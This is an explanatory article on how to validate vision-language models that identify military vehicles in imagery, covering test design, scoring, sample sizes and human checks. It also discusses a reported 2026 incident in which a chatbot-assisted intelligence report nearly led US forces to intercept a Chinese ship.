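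A demonstration and a test on 15 video-game clips are weak evidence for a claim about saving lives. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested". To test this one, researchers would need to give two groups of analysts the same images, with a realistic mix of mostly civilian vehicles, let only one group use the model, and count how many civilian vehicles each group labelled military.

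## What must a validation test contain?

A validation test establishes whether a model is reliable enough for one stated use. The December 2024 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which governs the operational testing of military AI, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Its rules on data and retesting still make sense for a vision-language model, but a tester has to add rules for prompts and free text.

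An organisation that wants to use a model on images of vehicles will usually have to build its own test, because public benchmarks are little help. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only about 2 percent of benchmarking studies on language models concern defence, and that most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

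### The use and the labels

The tester starts by writing down who will use the model's answers and for what decision. A false tank detection wastes a minute of the analyst's time if the answers only decide which drone images to open first, but it changes the estimate if they feed a count of a brigade's remaining tanks.

Passing a validation test qualifies a model only for the stated use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that models and their data need to be accredited for a specific purpose, and suggests asking about conditions just outside it: "Does performance degrade gracefully at the boundaries, or can it suddenly break?" Test design matters as well as the score. NGA (2024) launched an accreditation pilot for models that analyse imagery, which evaluates how a programme develops and tests its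 models.

The test also needs a list of labels, at the level of detail that the decision requires. The list should include "other", for images that show the vehicle well enough to rule out every listed type, and "cannot tell", for images that lack the detail to decide. A broader label such as "tracked armoured vehicle" is also useful, because it lets the model give the general class without guessing the exact type.

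The test must also specify the format of the answer, because format can greatly affect a model's score. *Front-to-Back* (2026), a test of matching different views of the same vehicle, requires the model to pick one listed candidate, give all the candidates probabilities that sum to one, and explain its reasoning in a single sentence. When Kisel and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision to write the name of a class, it scored 43 percent against the original labels, but when they asked for the class's number in the list, it scored 8 percent. GPT-4o's score fell only from 74 to 70 percent. The test should therefore use the same format as the model's eventual users.

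### Ground truth and expert agreement

The best ground truth comes from a source independent of the test image, such as a range log of each vehicle's type, serial number and position, or a close photograph taken at the same time. Experts who label vehicles from the test images alone may mistake a howitzer seen from the front for a tank, just as the model does. The test would then count the model's mistake as a correct answer.

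Even careful labels contain errors. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 everyday photographs from a standard collection. In 9.6 percent of them, the original label matched nothing in the picture, although other objects from the collection's list of labels were present. Annotators then reviewed the hardest cases again. Among single-object images where the new label contradicted the original and GPT-4o's answer contradicted the new label, they judged the new label completely wrong about half the time.

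Label errors limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to have a 2 percent error rate, and the test cannot show that its true error rate is below 1 percent, however many images it uses.

Annotators should work separately and without seeing the model's answers. In the first round of labelling by Kisel and colleagues, annotators saw 20 model predictions beside each photograph as a reminder of the class names. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators' choices. In the second round, annotators saw the competing labels in random order and didn't know which came from a model.

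To measure how far two experts agree, a tester can use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each expert labels 80 of 100 vehicles "lorry" and 20 "tank", and they agree on 86. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is 0.18 / 0.32, or 0.56. The 86 percent sounds better than it is. Both experts wrote "tank" for 13 vehicles, and only one of them did so for another 14, so they disagreed on more than half of the possible tanks.

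Images on which experts disagree should stay in the test as a separate group, with their labels settled from records. These are often the hardest images, and dropping them raises every score. If most experts cannot name a vehicle from the image alone, "cannot tell" is a reasonable answer, and a model that gives the exact name may be guessing or relying on the background. Each image therefore needs one entry for what the vehicle is and another for what a competent person can tell from the image.

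### Which images to include

A test made up of clear pictures of listed vehicles leaves out most of what goes wrong in use.

| Group | What it tests | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes, such as tanks and self-propelled howitzers | Systematic confusion | The correct type |
| Civilian vehicles, including excavators and tractors | False alarms | "Civilian vehicle" |
| Wrecks | Whether damage changes the label | The type if it is still visible, and "destroyed" |
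| Decoys | Whether a copy passes for a real vehicle | "Decoy", or "cannot tell" if the image shows no difference |
| Unfamiliar variants, such as a tank with added armour | Whether small changes alter the name | The usual type |
| Vehicles that are not on the list | Whether the model forces a name | "Other" |
| Scenes without vehicles | Invention | "No vehicle" |

The test set doesn't have to contain these groups in realistic proportions, because the tester can adjust for base rates afterwards. A realistic mix would contain too few tanks to measure recall. But the civilian vehicles should be of the kinds found in the region where the model will be used, since a model that identifies European vans correctly may still misidentify a local farm vehicle.

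The images should also come from the sensors, distances, weather and regions of actual use. Six types of vehicle, three distances, three kinds of weather and two regions make 108 combinations. The Department of Defense manual names combinatorial testing as one technique for systematically covering interactions between conditions. In this example, 18 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair, such as each type of vehicle in each kind of weather. Testing them can reveal that the model has trouble with howitzers in snow, but measuring how often it misidentifies them takes many more images.

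The manual allows a test set to include computer-generated images, which can supply scenes that are rare or dangerous to photograph. Before relying on them, a tester should compare the model's errors on real and generated images of the same vehicles, because a model might do well on clean game graphics but badly on photographs of muddy vehicles, or the reverse.

### Keeping the test separate from the training data

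Developers often set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. If they choose the images at random, near copies will end up in both the training and test sets. For example, a collection might have ten video frames of each vehicle, with a random fifth of all frames going into the test set. For any test frame, the chance that the training set contains no other frame of the same vehicle is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million.

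The manual requires an independent test set that shares no instance with the training data and that the developers never receive. It should include both familiar situations and ones unlike those in the training data. However, two frames taken a second apart count as different instances, so a vehicle test set must also have no place, date or individual vehicle in common with the training data. In the radar test by Ramirez and colleagues, the training and test images showed the same vehicles. Readers can tell only because the paper lists serial numbers, which is a good reason for every test to record them.

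Engineers should also keep the test images separate from decisions made during development. If they try ten prompts on the test images and keep the best, that prompt's score is partly luck. They should choose the prompt using other images and run the test after development is finished.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, which may contain any photograph on the web, so the safest test images are ones taken after the model's release and never published. A tester who has to use older pictures can search the web for copies and compare the model's accuracy on published and unpublished images of the same vehicle types. Much higher accuracy on the published images suggests that the model has memorized some of them, though they may also be easier to identify because published photographs tend to be clearer.

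Testing a hosted model sends every test image to the company that runs it, so the tester needs a contract that forbids the company from keeping the images or training on them. The tester also needs new images for the next round of testing.

### Scoring free text

The tester has to decide which answers count as correct before seeing any of them. Otherwise the tester can adjust the mapping from words to labels to fit the model's mistakes, as in Ranasinghe and colleagues' keyword rule. Here is how a written rule might treat answers about a T-72.

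| Answer | If the task is to name the type | If the task is to name the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Soviet main battle tank" | Correct | Too broad |
| "T-72 or T-90" | Correct | Too broad |
| "Not a T-72 but a T-90" | Correct | Wrong |
| "Armoured vehicle" | Too broad | Too broad |
| "Self-propelled howitzer" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The image is too blurred to tell" | No answer | No answer |

Simple text matching gets some of these wrong. Yu and colleagues count a short answer as correct if it contains the right name, a rule that would accept "not a T-72 but a T-90" when the vehicle is a T-72. Exact matching is too strict and rejects "T72" for "T-72". *Beyond Localization* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, therefore defines both a strict score and a relaxed one. The relaxed score allows synonyms, some partial matches, and the name of a class instead of a particular instance. For vehicles, accepting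 class names could make "tank" a correct answer for a T-72, which is fine only if the user needs only the general type of vehicle.

The choice of scoring rule can change the result by ten percentage points. In a pilot for *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which also concerns spatial questions, GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions in its own words, and 45 percent of the answers were fully correct. Half credit for partly correct answers raised the score to 55 percent, almost the same as the 55.5 percent the model got on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Half credit makes little sense if the answer will trigger a decision, because an analyst cannot act on a partly correct identification.

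In that pilot, another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. A second AI judge agreed with it on whether an answer was fully correct in 96 percent of cases and disagreed on about eight answers. *CLASH* (2025), a test of whether models notice contradictions between pictures and text, compared text matching with two AI judges and found differences of typically 1 to 3 percentage points. Differences of that size are small enough for ranking models but far too large for showing that an error rate is below 1 percent. To show that, people need to check the marking, including a random sample of the answers marked correct, because a wrong answer marked correct makes the model look safer than it is.

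### Scoring a whole description

A description can name every vehicle it mentions correctly and still leave out an ambulance. To catch this, the tester lists everything relevant in the image, splits the description into separate claims, and matches the two lists. Two shares summarise the result:

invented share = claimed objects that are not there / all claimed objects

missed share = real objects that the description omits / all real objects

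Suppose an image shows three tanks, two lorries and an ambulance, and the model reports "four tanks and two lorries". Five of the six reported vehicles match, so the invented share is one sixth. The missed share is also one sixth, because the ambulance is absent from the report. But the model may have detected the ambulance and labelled it a tank, which is a different and more dangerous error than overlooking it. Only positions can show which error occurred, so the model should mark each vehicle on the image or describe its location.

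Both shares count all objects equally, so one missed ambulance has little effect on them if the model counts a hundred lorries correctly. The test therefore needs a separate list of things that a description must never omit, such as people, medical markings and signs of surrender. The tester should also score claims about the surroundings, because a model can identify every lorry correctly and still describe a bridge that is not in the picture.

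A vehicle test needs different scoring rules from ordinary image classification. When a photograph shows several objects, as 38 percent of theirs did, Kisel and colleagues accept any one of the correct labels, so a model isn't penalized for ignoring the other objects. They also count every answer as correct when a photograph shows none of the listed objects. That rule is sensible for comparing classifiers on a fixed list, but in a vehicle test it would reward a model for reporting a tank in an empty field.

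### How many images are enough

If a model's true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that misnames 18 percent of vehicles has a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on a 15-image test.

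When there are some errors, the tester needs an interval around the measured rate. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails on small samples. For 18 correct answers out of 20, it gives a range of 77 to 103 percent. For 20 out of 20, it gives a range of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

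[a + z²/2n ± z √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where a is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96. For 18 out of 20 this gives 70 to 97 percent. A purchaser who needs at least 80 percent doesn't know whether this model is good enough.

Testers need a large sample to confirm that an error rate is low. The table shows how many independent images they need to rule out a given error rate with 95 percent confidence.

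| Error rate to rule out (%) | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each class under each condition. Showing an error rate below 1 percent for six classes in three kinds of weather would take at least 18 × 299 = 5,382 images, which is more than most armies could collect for rare vehicles. It is more practical to require such a low rate only where an error would be worst and accept a higher limit elsewhere.

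A test of the minimum size can also fail good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of identifying all 299 images without an error. It is more likely to pass a test with a larger sample that allows a few errors.

The images have to be independent, and ten pictures of one tank are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction that enlarges the standard error according to how strongly results within a group resemble each other. If every vehicle appears in m images, and r is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, n images are worth only

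n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 vehicles in ten images each and r = 0.5, 300 images are worth about 55. If the model either always recognises a vehicle or never does, they are worth 30. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction is itself unreliable when the data are few. The simplest safe method is to count vehicles instead of images.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A model that samples its words at random can name the same vehicle differently on different runs. Running 300 images five times shows how often the labels change, but it still tests only 300 cases. The tester should also report how many images got more than one label, because average accuracy can be the same for a model that always misidentifies the same tenth of the vehicles and one that misidentifies every vehicle about a tenth of the time.

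The test should also vary the prompt. A tester can collect five or six ways real users ask the question, including leading ones such as "is this a T-72?", and run them all. If accuracy is 92 percent with the official wording and 75 percent with a common alternative, users will not get 92 percent unless the software standardizes the wording. The tester should therefore compare the lowest score with the limit.

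Other images in the conversation can also affect a model's answer. Kisel and colleagues sent images to two models ten at a time. When all ten came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy against the original labels rose from 76 to 86 percent and Qwen3-VL's from 63 to 77 percent, because the models often gave the whole batch one label. Against the corrected labels, the gains were smaller, at 4 and 7 points. A test folder sorted by vehicle type could accidentally raise the score in the same way. Accuracy could instead fall when an analyst uploads ten vehicles from one column, if the model misidentifies the first and repeats the name. Testers should submit images one at a time or in random order, unless users will work in batches.

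### Comparison with human analysts

A validation test should compare the model with human analysts on the same images, because an error rate of 8 percent may be a reason to reject a model or to adopt it, depending on how well people do. The analysts should have the same label list and context as the model, and a realistic time limit. A simple baseline also helps, because a vision-language model may not be worth its extra complications if an old classifier does just as well. *Front-to-Back* includes random choice and two image-matching programs that use no language as baselines.

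Because the model and the analysts see the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare them. Suppose that on 300 images the analysts make 24 errors and the model makes 15, and that both are wrong on 9 of the images. The analysts alone are then wrong on 15 images, and the model alone on 6. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 8 percent of the time, so the test is not yet firm evidence that the model is more accurate.

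If analysts will work with the model, the test also has to measure how well they perform together. CSIS calls a comparison of the same task with and without AI an "uplift study" and recommends that defence organisations run such studies routinely. Analysts remember images they have seen, so each should assess one half of the test images with the model and the other half without it. The halves should be swapped for half of the analysts.

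### Acceptance limits

The limits for an acceptable result must be set before the test, because limits set after seeing the results tend to fall just below the model's score. NIST, the American standards institute, advises developers to define acceptable limits for performance, including for the distribution of errors, and to plan what to do if a system exceeds them. A vehicle test needs a separate limit for each kind of error that matters: civilian vehicles labelled military, tanks missed, and intact vehicles labelled destroyed.

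A test that sets only a minimum overall accuracy would let serious failures through. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 159 photographs of four members of the weasel family, labelled by an expert. It got 84 percent right, including every weasel and every domestic ferret, but recognised only 5 of the 28 polecats (18 percent). The polecat is the ferret's wild ancestor and looks very much like it. The same model would have scored higher overall on a test with fewer polecats.

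The limit should apply to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, not to the measured rate. If recall has to be at least 80 percent, 18 correct out of 20 does not pass, because the interval reaches down to 70 percent. Under this rule, the test has to show that the model meets the limit, and the supplier has a reason to pay for a larger test. However, a good model facing 20 separate limits may well fail one by bad luck, so limits should cover only the errors that matter.

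### When to test again

A validation result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, software and sensor that was tested. Under the Department of Defense manual, programmes should plan to re-evaluate when they add new sensors or data feeds, and should consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for other hardware. They should also monitor the system after deployment and be able to restore an earlier version if problems appear.

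Hosted models need particular care, because a company can change one without changing the model's name. *Front-to-Back* gives the dates of its runs, 24 June to 5 July 2026, so readers know which period the results describe. A user can go further by paying for a fixed version and running the same hundred images every week. If several answers change when nothing else has, the model needs a full test.

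Every retest needs some new images, even after a change as small as a new sentence in the prompt. Rerunning the old images shows which answers have changed, but it is less useful for showing that the model is now reliable, because the engineers probably made the change to correct errors on those images.

### An example that passes on average

Here is an invented test, filled in from beginning to end.

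| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Sort drone images so that artillery specialists see howitzers first and tank specialists see tanks first |
| Labels | Tank, self-propelled howitzer, armoured carrier, military lorry, civilian vehicle, other, cannot tell |
| Ground truth | Range records for military vehicles, close photographs for the rest |
| Images | 1,300, each of a different vehicle, from places and dates absent from the training data |
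| Scoring | Word list fixed before the first run; "cannot tell" does not count as correct |
| Limit on accuracy | At least 90 percent overall |
| Limit on recall | At least 80 percent for every class |
| Limit on false alarms | Less than 1 percent of civilian vehicles labelled military |
| Retest | After any change of model, prompt or camera |

The model gave these answers. The intervals are Wilson intervals.

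| True class | Vehicles | Correct | "Cannot tell" | Wrong | Correct (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 150 | 141 | 4 | 5 | 94 | 89–97 |
| Self-propelled howitzer | 60 | 33 | 3 | 24 | 55 | 42–67 |
| Armoured carrier | 150 | 138 | 5 | 7 | 92 | 87–95 |
| Military lorry | 140 | 133 | 3 | 4 | 95 | 90–98 |
| Civilian vehicle | 700 | 686 | 12 | 2 | 98 | 97–99 |
| Unlisted vehicle | 100 | 88 | 7 | 5 | 88 | 80–93 |
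| All | 1,300 | 1,219 | 34 | 47 | 94 | 92–95 |

The model passes on accuracy by a wide margin. It also passes on false alarms, because it labelled two civilian vehicles as military and the test allows two such errors in any sample of 628 or more. Five of the six classes meet the minimum for recall, although the unlisted vehicles barely do.

The howitzers fail. Even the top of their interval is well below 80 percent, so sample size doesn't explain the failure. Howitzers are fewer than one in twenty of the vehicles, so they barely affect the average. If the model had misnamed every howitzer, its accuracy would still have been 91 percent.

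The confusion matrix shows that the model labelled 22 of the 24 misnamed howitzers "tank". The error is systematic, since the model gave that label to 19 of the 25 howitzers that faced the camera but only 3 of the other 35.

The model cannot be used for this task because it would send more than a third of the howitzers to the wrong specialists. Its owner could train it on more frontal views, or merge the two labels into "tank or self-propelled howitzer" and have a person separate them. With the merged label, 199 of the 210 vehicles would count as correct if three of the five mislabeled tanks had been labeled howitzers. But because the owner would have chosen the merged label after seeing these results, the model would have to pass another test on unseen vehicles.

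## What checks stand between a model's description and a decision?

Once in use, a model that has passed its validation test will still misname some vehicles. Whether a wrong name does harm depends on what happens next. An analyst reads it, it goes into a report and a database, and an officer may act on it. Someone could catch the error at any of these steps, but in a recent American case an error got past most of them. That case concerned a ship's cargo, and no published account mentions imagery, but a wrong vehicle name could get through in much the same way.

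### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

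US forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found the mistake.

The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026).

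| Possible check | What is known about it | Did it stop the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst compares the chatbot's answer with the manifest | Unknown whether this happened | No |
| A second person reviews the report before it circulates | Unknown whether anybody did | No |
| Readers and planners question the report | They began preparing to board | No |
| Officials examine the report before the operation | They found the use of AI and the error | Yes |

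Nobody has explained publicly what made the officials look again. If it was a routine step required before every boarding, that step would probably catch the next error of this kind, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next error may get through. One success is also weak evidence of how often late checks work, because errors that nobody notices are not counted as near misses. Three senators have asked inspectors general to find out whether other serious failures occurred that the public has not heard about, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

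Having several checks helps only if each one can catch what the others miss. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of errors that get past three successive checks, the share that gets past all of them is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃,

where each m counts only the errors that reached that check. Suppose each of three reviewers goes back to the original evidence and misses a fifth of the errors, whatever the others missed. Of 1,000 errors, 8 get through. Now suppose the second and third reviewers read only the finished report, and so miss 80 and 90 percent of what reaches them. Then 144 errors get through, although just as many people have approved the report.

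### How a guess loses its uncertainty

A finished report often contains less doubt than the answer it came from. Here is an invented example.

| Step | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model's description | "A tracked vehicle with a turret, probably a tank, possibly a self-propelled howitzer" | |
| Analyst's note | "Probable tank by the tree line" | The howitzer |
| Report | "One tank by the tree line" | The word "probable" |
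| Database | Type: tank; number: 1 | The sentence, and perhaps the link to the image |
| Map | A tank symbol | The date and source, unless the user opens the entry |

The analyst shortened a long sentence, the report's author wanted a clear one, and the database's "type" field accepted only one value. Nobody invented anything, but an officer looking at the map cannot tell this tank from one that a patrol photographed at close range.

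The loss matters more when somebody adds up the entries. If each of 100 entries had a 70 percent chance of being a tank, the database lists 100 tanks when there are probably about 70.

Combining several guesses in a report also hides uncertainty. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a vehicle is a tank, a 90 percent chance that it belongs to a particular brigade if it is a tank, and a 70 percent chance that it arrived this week if both are true. Each claim is more likely true than not, but the chance that "a tank of that brigade arrived this week" is only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

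Keeping a word such as "probable" does not solve the problem if readers understand it differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 American estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance.

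American intelligence agencies share a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A language model can easily write "likely" without estimating a probability, because the word is common in intelligence reports.

The analyst's second use of AI, to reformat the analysis, therefore deserves as much attention as the first. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. It is not known whether the chatbot's original answer expressed any doubt, but if it did, the reformatting could have removed it.

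For vehicles, a partial remedy is to store the name with the image's number, the model and its version, any alternative names from the model, and whether a person has looked at the image. A reader who doubts "tank" could then check the image. The entry would also make it possible to correct every copy when somebody finds a mistake, which did not happen with the school in Minab.

### When one guess confirms itself

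Circular confirmation occurs when a claim comes back by another route and somebody counts it as new evidence. Suppose a model labels a vehicle "tank" and an analyst copies the label into a report. An officer later asks a chatbot about the same place, and the chatbot retrieves the report and uses it to answer. The officer now has a detection, a report and a chatbot's answer, all based on the model's label for a single image.

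In the earlier example of a road where 2 percent of vehicles are tanks, one "tank" label raised the probability that the vehicle was a tank to 27 percent. A copy of that label should leave the probability at 27 percent, because the copy would exist whether or not the label was right. An officer who mistakes the copy for a second, independent sighting would raise it to 87 percent.

Several ordinary practices could produce such loops. NGA writes that detections from Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, feed into multiple other platforms, so the same detection may appear on two systems that users see as unrelated.

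NGA also wants to improve how it converts analysts' recorded observations into training labels. This is a sensible use of expert knowledge, but if an analyst has accepted a model's wrong label, the next model may learn the error from that analyst's record. The two models' agreement would then look like confirmation. A test that used the same records as ground truth would count the shared error as correct.

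Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that a positive identification should not rest on one source, and that overlapping sources should agree. He had hopes for multimodal models, which can turn the output of computer vision into text. These models can help compare sources, but a sentence generated from a detection is not a second source. A radar image taken an hour later would count as a second source if whoever interprets it has not seen the first label.

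Most of this is easy to check if every claim is recorded with its image number. Two reports that trace back to the same image count as one.

### Do people correct wrong labels?

Armed forces commonly answer worries about AI errors by saying that a person makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Middle East during the Iran war, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. This protects against a wrong label only if the person notices the error.

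People often follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. One of the clearest measurements comes from medicine, where specialists also name what they see in difficult images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 images.

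The last column below combines the published figures in the proportions of that set, 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 | 20 | 62 |
| Moderate | 81 | 25 | 64 |
| Extensive | 82 | 46 | 71 |

The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. The less experienced radiologists were right less often, because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones. The most experienced were right about as often as the suggestions. Experience helped a great deal, but even experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

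Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to the military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

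Random advice can make people less accurate. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time, is contradicted at random on half the images and changes their answer in 60 percent of those cases would end up right only 58 percent of the time. The participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real operation. The images were also hard to judge from memory, which gave people a good reason to look for help.

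Knowing a little about AI may not protect people from relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice attributed to a human or to an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with somewhat more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. NGA's training course in responsible AI ends with a pledge to use AI responsibly, but testing how many planted errors its graduates catch would better measure whether the course works.

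None of these experiments tested military image analysts, so applying the results to analysts is speculative. If analysts caught wrong vehicle labels as often as the most experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions, they would remove about 22 of the 49 false "tank" labels in the road example and leave 27. That would be useful, but a commander who trusted the remaining labels because an analyst had checked them would still be badly misled.

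One check is to have analysts write down their own identification before they see the model's answer. Their judgement is then independent, and a disagreement shows which images need another look. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar designs with 199 people who judged the nutritional content of meals. Making people think before they accepted the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so users under time pressure may well switch such a feature off.

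### The "machine-generated" label

Readers can question a machine's work only if they know a machine did it. In 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was putting a standard notice on intelligence products that no human had worked on. The notice includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which includes satellite images and maps). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the notice also has a matrix showing which steps were automatic, so a reader can tell whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in the matrix from information about the product.

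Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The ship case supports his view, because officials learned only just before the operation that AI had helped produce the report. A notice at the top of the report might have led somebody to check the cargo days earlier.

But NGA's notice would not have appeared on that report, which came from another part of the military. The report also wasn't fully automatic, since an analyst chose the question, accepted the answer and circulated the result. People probably use chatbots this way more often than they leave them to work alone. A notice used only for products that no human has touched would miss these cases. If it covered every use of AI, it might soon appear on nearly everything and lose its effect.

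Judging by the details NGA has released, the notice describes how a product was made but not how likely it is to be wrong, though the full text is not public and may include more. The same notice could appear on output from a detector that finds 99 percent of large aircraft on open runways and from a model that guesses between two howitzers. If an officer copies one sentence from a marked product into a briefing, the notice will be lost unless the software copies it too.

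### What accreditation examines

An agency can also check a model before anyone uses it. In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot scheme for this called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. NGA says the scheme examines how a developer builds and tests a model.

NGA's accreditation of models is valuable because it should reveal weaknesses such as test images that also appeared in training. However, it does not measure how often a model calls a howitzer a tank in the images that a particular brigade collects. Laboratory accreditation has a similar limit, since it covers a laboratory's methods but does not guarantee individual results. NGA's public descriptions also give no maximum error rate.

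It is less clear whether the scheme covers written descriptions. At the press meeting where Whitworth announced it, a reporter asked whether it was specifically for generative AI. Whitworth answered "In our own way" and said the pilot concerned computer vision "and that form of generative AI" (Defense Writers Group transcript, 2024). He contrasted this with large language models and suggested "visual transformer" as a better name for what he meant. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that the pilot would address both traditional computer vision and generative AI.

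The two accounts are compatible if "generative" refers to newer models that process images. They don't establish that anyone at NGA checks the sentences a vision-language model writes.

The scheme's next stage appears to focus on detectors. In spring 2026 NGA opened the "Computer Vision Model Accreditation Campaign" (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026), which ran until 21 July and let companies submit models to a 90-day process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* explains that accredited models could help a firm win contracts because they would count as vetted for operational use.

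The gap matters for systems that combine the two kinds of model. An accredited detector might label a vehicle "armoured vehicle, 0.7", and an unaccredited language model might then write "a T-72 guarding the crossroads". The language model has added both the vehicle's type and what it is doing, but a user who knows that the system contains an accredited model could easily assume that the accreditation covers the whole sentence.

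Whitworth declined to say whether NGA would require accreditation of commercial companies. He did say that if a defence or geospatial system uses a model to call an identification "probable" or confirmed, NGA would expect that model to be accredited. If NGA enforces this, the check would come at the right point, when a label starts to count as intelligence.

### American and British rules

The Defense Department's rules leave a similar gap. The December 2024 version of its testing manual excludes generative AI for now. Caution about unsuitable tests is reasonable, but the exclusion means the manual gives a programme no approved way to show that a vision-language model is ready for operations.

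In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) quotes the department as saying that one purpose is to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". According to MeriTalk, the networks handle information up to the secret level and some that is more tightly restricted. Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the department and seven of the companies how the agreements limit military uses.

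A separate directive, 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires rigorous testing, and it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every shot. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report is not one, so the ship report could have led to the use of force without coming under the testing requirements.

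The department also has general principles that AI should be traceable, reliable and governable. But according to Schuler's account of CNN's findings, different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output. Ornedo quotes one of CNN's sources as saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly troops.

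An earlier American rule addressed the ship report's problem more directly. A framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers that it was. However, an analyst who had added a sentence or two could argue that the analysis was no longer based solely on AI. The administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticised in their letter, according to IANS.

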